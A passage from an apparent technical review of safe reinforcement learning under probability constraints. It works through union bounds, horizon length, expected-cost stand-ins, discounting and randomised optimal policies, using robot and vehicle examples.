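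If the designer knows only the risk at each step as judged from the start, multiplying the chances of staying safe at each step does not generally give the chance of staying safe throughout. But the probability that at least one of several events happens is always at most the sum of their probabilities, which is called the *union bound*. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this bound to turn predictions about single steps into a guarantee for $n$ steps in environments that change over time. The method predicts a cautious lower limit for the agent's distance from danger at each future step, and the real distance falls below that limit with probability at most $q$. The agent misjudges which conditions it is in with probability at most $\alpha$. The chance of avoiding danger for all $n$ steps is then at least $1 - \alpha - nq$.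 With $\alpha = 2\%$ and $q = 1\%$, this lower bound is 78% for 20 steps, and there is no guarantee from 98 steps on.

One way to stop the erosion is to fix the total risk in advance and divide it among the steps. *RECREG* (2026) does this with a *shield*, a component that replaces the agent's proposed action when the predicted risk is too high. At step $t$, the shield allows an action only if the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state stays below a small budget $\epsilon_t$, assuming that a cautious backup policy takes over immediately afterwards. If the budgets add up to no more than $\delta$, and the backup policy is safe enough from the start, the agent avoids unsafe states for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$. In an endless run, however, the budgets must shrink towards zero. For example, budgets that start at 2.5% and halve at each step add up to 5%, but by the tenth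 step the budget is only about 0.005%, and the backup policy would probably be in control most of the time.

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, keep the long horizon but avoid planning over it at every step. They object that when the noise has no upper bound, controllers that limit only the risk in the next instant let small probabilities of a violation add up. Their controller uses a long-horizon safety probability, calculated as a function of the state. At each moment it checks how that probability is about to change and picks actions that keep it above the required level. Each decision is fast because it considers only the next instant. Most of the computation goes into estimating the long-horizon probability, which can be done before the robot starts moving.

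### Why the horizon is usually finite

Gaussian noise can be of any size, so a large enough disturbance can push an agent out of the safe set. Suppose the chance of this is at least $p$ at every step, whatever the agent does. The probability of staying safe for $N$ steps is then at most $(1-p)^N$, which tends to zero as $N$ grows. If $p$ is one in 10,000, that probability is no more than 37% after 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes at ten steps per second. Under these conditions, no positive lower limit on the probability of staying safe can hold forever, so the horizon has to be finite.

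Gao, Johansson and Xie proved that, for a system whose rules do not change over time, a safety guarantee over an infinite horizon is possible only if the safe set contains a region where the agent can stay with certainty. In their example, a robot moves on a 4-by-4 grid with obstacles. Its forward move works 80% of the time and otherwise drifts to one side, but one cell holds the robot permanently once it arrives. Because the robot cannot hit an obstacle after reaching that cell, there is a set of states from which it can avoid the obstacles forever with probability at least 0.9.

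*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) relaxes the usual assumption that the noise is bounded. It adds up the probabilities that the *first* violation happens at step 1, at step 2 and so on. A run can have only one first violation, so the sum is the probability that a run ever has a violation. The constraint can be satisfied if, under some policy, these probabilities shrink fast enough that the infinite sum is at most $\delta$.

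This can happen with unbounded noise if the noise fades, either with time or as the system approaches its target. Suppose that the expected squared distance to the target at step $t$ is at most $c\rho^t$ times its starting value $\|x_0\|^2$, with $\rho < 1$, and that every unsafe state has a squared distance of at least $a$. By Markov's inequality, the chance of being unsafe at step $t$ is at most $c\rho^t\|x_0\|^2/a$. Summing over all steps gives a sufficient condition:

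$$\frac{c\,\|x_0\|^2}{a\,(1-\rho)} \le \delta .$$

The condition is very cautious. With $c = 1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the system has to start no farther from the target than about 7% of the distance between the target and the nearest unsafe state. The condition proves that the noise doesn't have to be bounded, but it is of little use for choosing where a robot may start. It is consistent with the result of Gao, Johansson and Xie, because noise that vanishes at the target lets the system come to rest there. A drone in gusty wind can't come to rest anywhere in the air, so its horizon has to stay finite.

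Cordiano and colleagues tested their learning method on a simulated vehicle that had to drive around a rectangular obstacle to a target, with the probability of ever hitting the obstacle limited to 10%. From one starting point, the vehicle hit the obstacle in 4.5% of 200 runs. With a controller that replanned six steps ahead using 25 random scenarios, it did so in 17%, though more scenarios would have made that controller safer and slower. They then tested their method from 185 starting points, with 500 runs each. The violation rate was within the limit for 168 starting points, between 10% and 20% for 11, and between 20% and 71% for six. They suggest that errors in the learned approximation and limited training data caused the rates above the limit. The noise in this test was bounded and the runs they describe lasted about 30 steps, so the experiment is better evidence for the learning method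 than for the claim about infinite horizons.

### What a short look-ahead misses

A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. At ten decisions per second, that is 40 steps. If a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, a crash is already unavoidable, because even under full braking the car reaches the pedestrian after 2 seconds, still moving at 10 m/s. But a check with $N = 10$ covers only the next second, during which the car travels at most 20 metres at its current speed, so the check gives a 100% chance of staying safe. If the check assumes that the car keeps its speed, it first detects a violation at 20 metres, when braking can only reduce the impact speed to about 14 m/s.

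Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, describe similar states and call them *irrecoverable*. From an irrecoverable state, which is not itself a violation, every sequence of actions leads to one. They assume that the violation follows within some number of steps $H^*$, which for a car is bounded by the time it takes to stop. A planner with an accurate model that looks at least $H^*$ steps ahead can recognise every irrecoverable state before entering it. The designer therefore has to specify only which states are violations and does not need to know in advance which are irrecoverable.

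A short horizon is less of a problem when the rolling constraint holds at every state the agent reaches. A policy that is still driving at full speed at 30 metres passes the ten-step test there but fails it on reaching 15 metres, so the policy as a whole breaks the constraint. Gao, Johansson and Xie get the same effect by working backwards. Their method first removes the positions from which the car will crash within a second, then the positions that inevitably lead to those, and continues until it reaches the true stopping distance. A short horizon is dangerous when the agent checks one state at a time as it drives, without this backward calculation having been done first.

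Making $N$ very large also causes problems. Thomas and colleagues predict the future with a learned model that feeds each prediction into the next, so errors build up as the horizon grows. They tried 5 and 10 steps on simulated robots that had to run without falling over (or, in one task, without the head touching the ground). Ten worked slightly better, and they used it throughout. That horizon suits a robot that topples quickly, but the result is little evidence of how long a horizon a car needs. The method of Gao, Johansson and Xie divides continuous states into a grid. Its error bound grows in proportion to $N$, so a horizon twice as long needs a grid twice as fine for the same accuracy.

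A longer delay before the crash also calls for a larger penalty if the agent learns from penalties. Thomas and colleagues charge an amount $C$ at every step after a violation and prove that safe actions are always preferable, in a deterministic environment, if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max},$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ has to exceed about 0.11 when the crash comes within 10 steps and about 0.5 when it may take 40. Discounting makes a distant crash look less serious, and the penalty has to make up for that.

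A sensible lower limit for $N$ is therefore the number of decision steps the agent needs to get out of a dangerous situation. Ten steps last one second for a car that makes ten decisions a second, and five seconds for one that makes two. Above that limit, the choice of $N$ depends on how far ahead the available predictions are accurate.

### When no action reaches the threshold

The car 30 metres from the pedestrian is still in the safe set because it has not hit anyone, but its highest achievable probability of staying safe over the next 40 steps is zero. Shen and colleagues accept a policy only if it meets the threshold at every state in the safe set. Taken literally, this requirement means that one such state rules out every policy, even if a good driver would never get into that state. The designer can fix this by removing such states from the safe set or by applying the constraint only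 to states the agent reaches.

Neither remedy helps if bad luck puts the agent in a state from which no plan gives a 95% probability of staying safe over the next N steps. A whole-episode constraint already allows for this, because the probability is assessed at the start and includes the unlucky runs. A rolling constraint applies the 95% requirement again from the agent's current state, so the controller can't find a plan that meets it but must still choose an action.

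The simplest response is to ignore reward for the moment and take the action with the highest $N$-step safety. *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (2025) proposes a less drastic response for controllers that replan at every step. When noise has made the constraint unreachable, the controller loosens it by the smallest amount that makes a plan possible again and continues its task under the loosened constraint. For example, if the best achievable safety is 80%, a controller built on this idea would accept about 80% for now instead of stopping with an error. Wang and colleagues likewise want the controller to report how much risk the agent faces in such a situation, so that a designer can decide how aggressively it should behave.

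If no policy can bring the measured risk down to the threshold $\delta$, the multiplier $\lambda$ grows without limit during training. Cordiano and colleagues use this to test which starting states are feasible. They compute a separate multiplier for each starting state, cap it at 400 in their experiment, and in practice treat a state as feasible only if its multiplier settles below the cap.

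## How much reward is lost by using expected cost as a stand-in for probability?

A designer who wants a probability constraint can still train with an expected-cost algorithm, because a strict enough limit on the expected number of violations also limits the probability of having any. But this limit rules out policies that the probability constraint would allow, and some of those policies earn more reward. The amount of reward lost depends mostly on how many violations occur in an episode that has at least one.

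### From a count to a probability

Let $U_t$ be 1 if the agent is in an unsafe state at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, so that the violation count $K$ is the sum of the $U_t$. By the union bound,

$$P(K \ge 1) \;\le\; \sum_t P(U_t = 1) \;=\; E\Big[\sum_t U_t\Big] \;=\; E[K].$$

A policy with $E[K] \le \delta$ therefore has a probability of at most $\delta$ of any violation, so it meets the threshold $h = 1-\delta$. The expected-cost problem with a cost of 1 per violation and a budget of $d = \delta$ can stand in for the probability problem. Paternain and colleagues use this stand-in to train safe policies with an ordinary primal-dual loop. Wachi and colleagues call such a replacement a *conservative approximation*, meaning that every policy it accepts also satisfies the original constraint. They trace the proof to a 2015 paper by Ono and colleagues on robotic space exploration. According to Cordiano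 and colleagues, control engineers have long used the same inequality to split one joint constraint over N steps into N separate constraints, each with a smaller risk allowance.

The expected-cost budget has to be very small to guarantee a low probability of violation. The union bound gives no guarantee once the expected number of violations reaches 1, so the budgets of 15 or 25 per episode in the experiments described earlier do not limit that probability.

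Paternain and colleagues write the constraint in terms of the average share of steps that are safe. In an episode of 21 steps, limiting the expected number of violations to 0.05 requires an average share of at least 99.76%. They point out that a 95% share is necessary for a 95% chance of a safe episode but not sufficient. A 95% share allows an average of 1.05 violations per episode, so the delivery robot could take its shortcut every time, with an expected count of 1 and a 10% chance of a violation.

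The converse of the union-bound argument fails too. Policy B, with its 100 violations in 1% of episodes, meets a threshold of 0.95, but its expected count of 1 is twenty times what the stand-in allows. For any policy that ever commits a violation,

$$E[K] = P(K \ge 1) \times E[K \mid K \ge 1],$$

where the last factor is the average number of violations in a bad episode. The stand-in in effect divides the risk allowance by this number. If every bad episode contains exactly one violation, the two constraints agree. Policy B's bad episodes contain 100, so a policy with the same kind of accident could have one in only 0.05% of episodes.

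### Solving the robot example

The delivery robot's shortcut earns 10 but has a 10% chance of a ten-step slip, and its safe detour earns 6. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability $p$, then

$$J_r = 6 + 4p, \qquad P(K \ge 1) = 0.1\,p, \qquad E[K] = 10 \times 0.1\,p = p.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the probability constraint requires $0.1p \le 0.05$, so the robot can take the shortcut half the time, for an expected return of 8.0. The stand-in requires $p \le 0.05$, so the robot can take the shortcut only one time in twenty, for an expected return of 6.2. Its probability of a violation is then 0.5%, a tenth of the allowed 5%, because the stand-in counts each slip ten times.

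| Risk allowance $\delta$ | Shortcut use, probability constraint | Return | Shortcut use, stand-in | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.00 | 0% | 6.00 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 6.40 | 1% | 6.04 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 8.00 | 5% | 6.20 |
| 0.10 | 100% | 10.00 | 10% | 6.40 |

The loss also depends on how often the robot makes decisions, which has nothing to do with safety. If its controller ran ten times as fast, a slip would last 100 steps instead of 10, but the robot would spend the same number of seconds in the hazard. The probability constraint would still allow the shortcut half the time, but the expected-cost constraint would allow it only 0.5% of the time, reducing the return to 6.02.

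Sometimes no policy meets the expected-cost limit, even when one meets the probability limit. If the detour also carried a 1% chance of a ten-step slip, its expected number of unsafe steps would be 0.1, double the budget, and the shortcut's would still be 1. No mixture of the two would meet the expected-cost limit, even though the detour alone would have a 99% chance of staying safe. Paternain and colleagues prove that some policy meets the expected-cost limit whenever some policy has a violation probability of at most $\delta$ divided by the number of steps. For 21 steps and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 0.24%.

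One remedy is to train with a larger budget, measure how often episodes contain a violation, and keep adjusting the budget. A budget of 0.5 gives the robot $p = 0.5$ and the full return of 8.0. The guarantee then comes from the measurement rather than the union bound, which is acceptable if the designer can run enough test episodes.

Adjusting the budget works here because the robot has only one risky route. It can fail if there is a second shortcut that earns 9 and has the same 10% chance of a slip, but where a slip leads to only one step in the hazard. Under the probability constraint, the two shortcuts are equally risky, so the robot uses the more rewarding one half the time and still earns 8.0. Under an expected-cost constraint, the new shortcut counts as ten times safer because its expected cost is a tenth as large. With a budget of 0.05, the robot takes the new shortcut half the time,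 earns 7.5, and has exactly a 5% probability of a violation. Any larger budget raises that probability above 5%, so no budget can recover the missing 0.5 while staying within the limit. The loss remains because expected cost and probability rank the two shortcuts differently.

(If the extra nine steps in the hazard do real damage, that ranking may be the better one. The loss is a loss only for a designer who really does care about the first violation alone.)

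### A bound on the loss

Chen and colleagues derive a general limit on how much return the stand-in can give up. They number the steps of an episode from 0 to $T$, so there are $T+1$ of them, and $T = 20$ for the robot. Write $P^\star$ for the best return under the probability constraint and $\hat P$ for the best return under the stand-in. Their Theorem 1 is

$$\hat P \;\le\; P^\star \;\le\; \hat P + \lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1} .$$

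The multiplier $\lambda$, taken at the optimum of the expected-cost problem, is the rate at which return increases as the designer lowers the required share of safe steps. Because that share is measured over $T+1$ steps, $\lambda$ is $T+1$ times the return gained per additional violation allowed.

The proof places the probability constraint between two expected-cost constraints:

1. Every policy that satisfies the stand-in also satisfies the probability constraint, by the union bound. This gives the lower limit.
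2. Every policy that satisfies the probability constraint keeps the average share of safe steps at or above $1-\delta$, because a fraction of at least $1-\delta$ of its episodes are safe at every step. So $P^\star$ cannot exceed the best return under this looser requirement.
3. The stand-in requires a share of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ and the looser problem requires $1-\delta$. The difference is $\delta T/(T+1)$. When the duality gap is zero, relaxing an expected-cost constraint never gains more than the current multiplier times the amount of relaxation, which gives the upper limit.

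The third step needs a zero duality gap, so Chen and colleagues assume that the policy class can represent any policy. If the policy is a neural network, the upper limit includes an additional error term that shrinks as the network grows.

For the robot with $\delta = 0.05$, allowing one more expected violation would raise the return by 4. One violation is 1/21 of an episode, so $\lambda = 21 \times 4 = 84$, and the width of the interval is $84 \times 0.05 \times 20/21 = 4$. The theorem bounds the true optimum between 6.2 and 10.2, and the actual value is 8.0. The upper bound is useless here because the robot cannot earn more than 10 even without a constraint.

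The interval is wide because the theorem has to cover the worst case, in which a bad episode is unsafe from start to finish. If bad episodes contain at most $m$ violations, a policy that meets the probability constraint has an expected count of at most $m\delta$, and the same argument gives

$$P^\star - \hat P \;\le\; \lambda_1\,\delta\,(m-1),$$

where $\lambda_1 = \lambda/(T+1)$ is the price of one expected violation. Setting $m = T+1$ gives back the theorem. For the robot, $m = 10$ and $\lambda_1 = 4$, so the loss is at most $4 \times 0.05 \times 9 = 1.8$, which is exactly the difference between 8.0 and 6.2. A designer who knows how long an accident can last therefore gets a much more useful estimate than one who knows only the length of the episode.

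Chen and colleagues note that for long episodes the interval is roughly $\lambda\delta$ wide, which suggests that the two problems become equivalent as $\delta$ approaches zero. At $\delta = 0$ they are equivalent, since a policy that never commits a violation has an expected count of zero. Chen and colleagues caution that $\lambda$ depends on $\delta$ and may be large when the constraint is hard to satisfy.

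The width of the interval also depends on the length of the episode. If the robot's episodes lasted 210 steps and nothing else changed, $\lambda$ would be 840 and the interval would be 41.8 wide, but the true loss would still be 1.8.

A corollary limits the duality gap of the probability constraint itself. With $D^\star$ for the best value that any multiplier can achieve, Chen and colleagues show that

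$$P^\star \;\le\; D^\star \;\le\; P^\star + \lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1},$$

with the same $\lambda$ as before, so the duality gap is at most the width of the interval in the theorem. For the robot, the corollary allows a gap of up to 4, but the true gap is zero. At a price of 40 per unit of probability, or 0.4 per percentage point, the extra reward from the shortcut exactly pays for its risk, and $D^\star$ is 8.0.

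### Charging only the first violation

The loss comes entirely from charging for the second and later violations in an episode. Let $F_t$ be 1 if step $t$ is the *first* violation of the episode and 0 otherwise. At most one $F_t$ per episode can be 1, so

$$P(K \ge 1) = E\Big[\sum_t F_t\Big].$$

If $F_t$ is the cost at each step, the expected total cost equals the probability of a violation, so the probability constraint is the same as an expected-cost constraint. If the robot slips at step 8 and stays in the hazard until step 17, the ordinary cost adds up to 10 and the new cost to 1. The expected new cost is $0.1p$, so with a budget of 0.05 the robot takes the shortcut half the time and earns 8.0.

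The simplest way to incur the cost only once is to end the episode at the first violation. *Assured RL* (2020) assumes that any damage sends the agent to a terminal state. This is reasonable if a violation means a wrecked car, but it changes the task when the agent could have continued after a violation. If the delivery robot receives its reward on arrival, ending the episode at a slip reduces the shortcut's average return from 10 to 9, and the best return under the probability constraint from 8.0 to 7.5.

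The alternative is to let the episode continue and add one bit to the state, a safety flag, that records whether a violation has happened. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) uses the flag to reduce a condition on the whole run to a condition on the last state, since the final flag shows whether the run was safe throughout. Cordiano and colleagues start the flag at 1, set it to 0 at the first violation and define the cost as the drop in the flag from one step to the next. The flag can drop only once, so a run incurs the cost at most once.

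With this cost, Cordiano and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero, provided that some policy keeps the violation probability strictly below the limit. Their proof mixes a cautious policy and a risky one by choosing between them at random before the episode starts. The mixture's return and violation probability are both weighted averages of those of the two policies. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the allowed risk, meaning that each equal increase in allowed risk adds no more return than the last, and this rules out a gap. The corollary of Chen and colleagues allows for a gap because their policies choose each action from the current state alone, whereas Cordiano and colleagues let a policy use the whole history.

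When the probability can be constrained exactly, the usual reason for using expected cost instead is that it is easier to learn from. Mestres and colleagues found that the yes-or-no constraint tended to stall learning in their robot experiments, possibly because its signal is sparse, so they trained with a cumulative cost instead.

### What discounting does to the guarantee

So far, every violation has counted equally, whenever it happens. But many algorithms discount costs as well as rewards. One reason is that costs and rewards can be combined into a single signal only if they share a discount factor, as the formula in the survey by Wachi and colleagues requires. Discounting gives a violation at step $t$ a weight of only $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that weight is 0.61 at step 50 and less than 0.007 at step 500, so the expected discounted count can be small even if the agent is very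 likely to commit a violation late in the episode.

Mestres and colleagues calculate how much this weakens the guarantee. Their constraint spreads the risk allowance evenly over the steps and discounts both sides:

$$E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t U_t\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t .$$

At $\gamma = 1$ this is the stand-in. For smaller $\gamma$, their Proposition 4 guarantees only that

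$$P(\text{no violation}) \;\ge\; 1 - \kappa(\gamma)\,\delta, \qquad \kappa(\gamma) = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}.$$

Every violation up to step $T$ has a weight of at least $\gamma^T$, so the expected count is at most the discounted count divided by $\gamma^T$. The limit on the discounted count therefore keeps the expected count at or below $\kappa(\gamma)\,\delta$. By the union bound, the probability of any violation is at most the expected count, so it is also at most $\kappa(\gamma)\,\delta$. The correction factor $\kappa$ is 1 without discounting and otherwise grows quickly with episode length. The table uses $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

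| $T$ | Weight of a violation at step $T$ | $\kappa$ | Guaranteed probability of a safe episode | $\delta$ needed for a 95% guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.61 | 1.30 | 93.5% | 3.8% |
| 200 | 0.13 | 3.22 | 83.9% | 1.6% |
| 500 | 0.007 | 30.2 | none | 0.17% |

At $T = 50$ the loss is small. At $T = 500$ the formula gives a probability below zero, so it guarantees nothing. A tighter proof would not fix this, because the constraint allows agents that commit a violation in every episode. For example, an agent that stays safe for 500 steps and then commits a violation at the last step of every episode has a discounted violation count of 0.0066, which is under the limit of 0.0099.

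Episodes of 500 steps are not unusual. The humanoid robots that Mestres and colleagues trained choose 50 actions a second in 10-second episodes, or 500 steps, and their drone takes 1,000. They kept the discount factor below 1 because it worked better in their experiments, and they describe the proposition as loose compared with the safety they observed. That looseness is plausible for a walking robot, whose falls should not be concentrated at the end of an episode, but it is less reassuring for a task in which the danger comes last, such as landing a drone.

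To restore the full guarantee, the designer can replace $\delta$ in the constraint with $\delta/\kappa(\gamma)$, which reduces the limit on the discounted count to $\delta\gamma^T$. Paternain and colleagues derived the same limit for tasks without a fixed end, where it guarantees safety only up to a chosen step $T$. For $T = 500$ and $\delta = 0.05$ the limit is about 0.0003, so a risk in the first few steps has to be roughly 150 times smaller than the probability constraint would allow. With discounting, the designer therefore has to accept either a guarantee that fails late in the episode or a constraint that rules out most of the early risk the probability constraint would allow.

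Shen and colleagues replace the rolling constraint with a discounted one, which requires the expected discounted sum of violations over an infinite future to be at most $\delta$ from each safe state. Their Theorem 5 states that this approximation is conservative if $\gamma$ is large enough and N small enough. Discounting undercounts violations within the next N steps, but the infinite sum also includes violations after step N, which the rolling constraint ignores. The approximation is conservative if these later violations add at least as much to the sum as discounting removes from the first N steps.

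A robot with the same small chance of a violation at every step makes the condition concrete. The overcount is large enough whenever

$$N \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 99 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the stand-in allows a risk of about 0.05% per step. Over 20 steps this adds up to 1%, well within the allowance. Over 500 steps it adds up to 22%, more than four times the allowance.

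The proof by Shen and colleagues assumes that the discounted violations after step N are always positive, which need not be true. Suppose a robot must pass through a doorway on its next step and then parks where nothing can go wrong. No later violations make up for the discounting, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the stand-in allows a collision probability of 5.05% instead of 5%. This excess is trivial, but some excess remains for every $\gamma$ below 1 and every N, so the theorem needs the assumption that some risk always remains after step N. The argument of Paternain and colleagues implies that a limit of $\delta\gamma^N$ on the discounted sum would make this assumption unnecessary.

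The larger practical problem is that the theorem shows only that suitable values exist. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they give no explicit way to choose $\gamma$ for a given N, and they recommend a value close to 1 when safety must be conservative. Following this recommendation reduces reward. For the robot with constant risk, raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the permitted risk over 20 steps from 1% to 0.1%, even though the designer would have accepted 5%.

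In their tests on a simulated navigation task, the violation probability rose roughly in line with the expected cost, and at the same expected cost it was higher for longer horizons. They take this as support for the theorem. The results are broadly consistent with it, but they trained with cost limits of about 60 to 180, far above any limit at which the union bound guarantees anything.

Charging only the first violation does not remove the effect of discounting, though it makes the effect easier to interpret. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) charges a cost of 1 once, when the agent first becomes unsafe, and discounts it. The expected discounted cost then equals

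$$1 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,P(\text{safe up to step } k).$$

This equals the probability of a violation in an undiscounted episode that ends at random, as described earlier, after about 100 steps on average at $\gamma = 0.99$. The constraint is therefore exact for a robot whose missions end this way, but not for one that has to survive a fixed 500 steps.

Cordiano and colleagues avoid the problem by discounting the reward but not the cost, so a violation at step 500 adds as much cost as one at step 1. They include the current value of $\gamma^t$ in the state so that the policy can account for how heavily future rewards are discounted.

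## What does the best policy look like under a probability constraint?

In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent can act optimally without memory or randomness by taking one fixed action for each state (and each time step, if episodes have a fixed length). Under a probability constraint on the whole episode, the agent may have to remember whether a violation has already happened, and it may have to choose at random between two policies.

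### Why the agent needs to remember

The standard method for finding the best policy is *dynamic programming*. It computes the most reward an agent can earn from each state with one step to go, uses those values to find the best action in each state with two steps to go, and continues back to the start. The method works only if the reward an agent can still earn depends on its current state and not on how it got there.

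With a weight $\lambda$ on safety, the agent maximises $J_r(\pi) + \lambda\,P_\pi(\text{no violation})$. Dynamic programming can handle either term alone, because rewards add up step by step and the N-step safety probability follows the backward recursion described earlier. The sum is harder to handle because the best action in a given safe state may depend on whether the agent has already left the safe set. An agent that left and came back can no longer earn the $\lambda$, whatever it does next, while an agent in the same state that never left still can.

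### Solving backwards with a safety flag

Schmid and colleagues repair this by adding the safety flag $b$ to the state, with $b = 1$ until the first violation and $b = 0$ from then on. The agent collects $\lambda$ as a final bonus if the flag is still intact at the end of the episode. Written for rewards (Schmid and colleagues minimise costs, which only changes the signs), the recursion for a fixed $\lambda$ is

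$$J_T(s,b) = \lambda b, \qquad J_t(s,b) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + E\big[J_{t+1}(s',b')\big] \Big\},$$

where $b' = b$ if the next state $s'$ is safe and $b' = 0$ otherwise.

Suppose an agent one step from the end can either act carefully and earn nothing, or earn 3 by taking a 10% risk of a violation. At $\lambda = 40$ and with the flag at 1, the careful action is worth 40 and the risky one $3 + 0.9 \times 40 = 39$, so the agent acts carefully. With the flag at 0, the careful action is worth 0 and the risky one 3, so the agent takes the risk.

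The flag doubles the number of states but adds little computation. Once the flag is 0, $\lambda$ no longer appears in the calculation, so the algorithm solves for those states once and reuses the solution for every $\lambda$.

The remaining task is to find the right $\lambda$. A higher price never makes the best policy less safe, so the algorithm can look for the smallest $\lambda$ that meets the threshold by repeatedly halving an interval:

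1. Check the extremes. If the policy with the highest return already meets $h$, it is the answer. If even the safest policy falls short of $h$, the problem has no solution.
2. Start with an interval from 0 to the difference in return between those two policies, divided by the amount by which the safest policy exceeds $h$.
3. Solve the recursion for the midpoint and compute how safe the resulting policy is. If it is less safe than $h$, continue with the upper half of the interval, and otherwise with the lower half.
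4. When the interval is small enough, mix the policies from its two ends so that the overall safety is exactly $h$.

For the delivery robot with $h = 0.95$, the starting interval for $\lambda$ runs from 0 to $(10-6)/(1-0.95) = 80$. The shortcut has value $10 + 0.9\lambda$ and the detour has value $6 + \lambda$. When $\lambda$ is below 40, the robot always takes the shortcut and is 90% safe. When $\lambda$ is above 40, it always takes the detour and is 100% safe. No value of $\lambda$ makes either route exactly 95% safe, so the last step is necessary.

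Each halving also halves the bound on how far the mixture's return can fall below the optimum. After 20 halvings, the bound for the robot is about 0.00002. In a simulated navigation problem with a threshold of 0.6, Schmid and colleagues found a policy with a cost of 4,122, compared with 5,822 for a method based on the union bound.

Linear programming is an exact alternative for small problems. It works for expected-cost constraints because expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of how often the agent takes each action in each state. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) notes that a probability constraint breaks this linear structure. The flag restores it, because the probability of a safe episode is how often the agent finishes with the flag at 1.

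*Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) replaces the search with two linear programs, one for $\lambda$ and one for the values of the states. In one test, a simulated vehicle had to stay in the safe set for 15 steps with probability 0.9. The safest policy achieved 94.7% at a cost of 11.87, and the optimal one achieved 90.0% at a cost of 3.63. These figures come from a coarse grid model of the vehicle. On the continuous system, the optimal policy was safe only 86.4% of the time, so a designer would have to aim above the threshold or use a finer grid.

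Limiting the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a budget requires more than one bit of memory. Lu and Yi have the agent track how much of its budget remains. If each violation costs 1 and the budget is 5, the agent needs seven versions of every state, one for each remaining budget from 5 down to 0 and one for a budget it has exceeded. The safety flag is the special case where the budget is 0. When costs are not whole numbers, Lu and Yi round the starting budget down and each cost up, so rounding errors can only make the agent more cautious.

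### Why two policies are enough

Each deterministic policy can be plotted as a point, with safety on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis. The delivery robot's shortcut is at (0.90, 10) and its detour is at (1.00, 6). Choosing one of the two at random before the episode gives a weighted average of their safety values and of their returns, with the same weights, so the mixtures fill the straight line between the points. With many policies, the mixtures fill the region that a rubber band stretched around the points would enclose.

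The best policy for a given threshold lies on the upper edge of this region. The edge consists of corners, each of which is a deterministic policy, and of straight lines that join two corners. Any point on it therefore needs at most two policies. (Randomising during the episode adds nothing, because every policy of that kind has an equivalent mixture of deterministic ones.) If the threshold falls between two corners with safety $V_{\text{low}}$ and $V_{\text{high}}$, the agent should draw the safer policy with probability

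$$\frac{h - V_{\text{low}}}{V_{\text{high}} - V_{\text{low}}} .$$

For the robot this is $(0.95 - 0.90)/(1.00 - 0.90) = 0.5$, which gives the return of 8.0 found earlier.

The same picture shows why there is a duality gap. Choosing $\lambda$ sets the slope of a straight line, which is then lowered until it touches the region. The line can touch any corner, but never a point in a dent between corners. If the robot may only use deterministic policies, its best option at $h = 0.95$ is the detour, with a return of 6, while the best multiplier gives a dual value of 8, so the gap is 2. Letting the robot mix policies fills in the dent and closes the gap.

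Mixing is unnecessary if the upper edge is curved throughout, because every point on it is then a corner and one deterministic policy is enough. The delivery robot is a counterexample to Cordiano and colleagues' claim that their multiplier updates always converge to a deterministic policy that is both optimal and within the limit. As $\lambda$ approaches 40, the robot keeps switching between the shortcut, which is too risky, and the detour, which earns too little. Their proof assumes that the risk of successive policies converges, which doesn't happen here.

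### A coin flip in each state

Shen and colleagues reach a similar result for the rolling constraint, which applies afresh at every safe state. They consider only policies without memory and prove that the best of these needs at most two actions in each state, with a biased coin to choose between them. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return after action $a$ in state $s$, and $S_N(s,a)$ the probability of no violation in the next N steps, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterwards. In each state, the agent solves

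$$\max_{a_1,\,a_2,\,q}\; q\,Q(s,a_1) + (1-q)\,Q(s,a_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q\,S_N(s,a_1) + (1-q)\,S_N(s,a_2) \ge h .$$

The reason is the same as before, except that each point in the plane is now an action rather than a whole policy. The two actions and the bias of the coin can differ from state to state. At $h = 1$ the coin is unnecessary, because every action the agent might take has to be completely safe, so it can take the best safe action.

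If the robot could slip on its very next step, it could flip a fair coin between its two routes. If the slip comes later, the rolling constraint rules out the shortcut, because the robot has to meet the threshold again in the next state. The coin therefore gives the agent less freedom than a random draw before the episode.

In the version that Shen and colleagues train, with the threshold averaged over starting states, a single coin with the same bias in every state is enough to choose between two complete policies. Their proof averages the returns and safety of the two policies, which is correct if the agent flips the coin once per episode. But their procedure for running the policy flips it again at every step, which can give quite different results. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, a robot that keeps switching between them may drive straight into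 it.

### What changes under an expected-cost constraint

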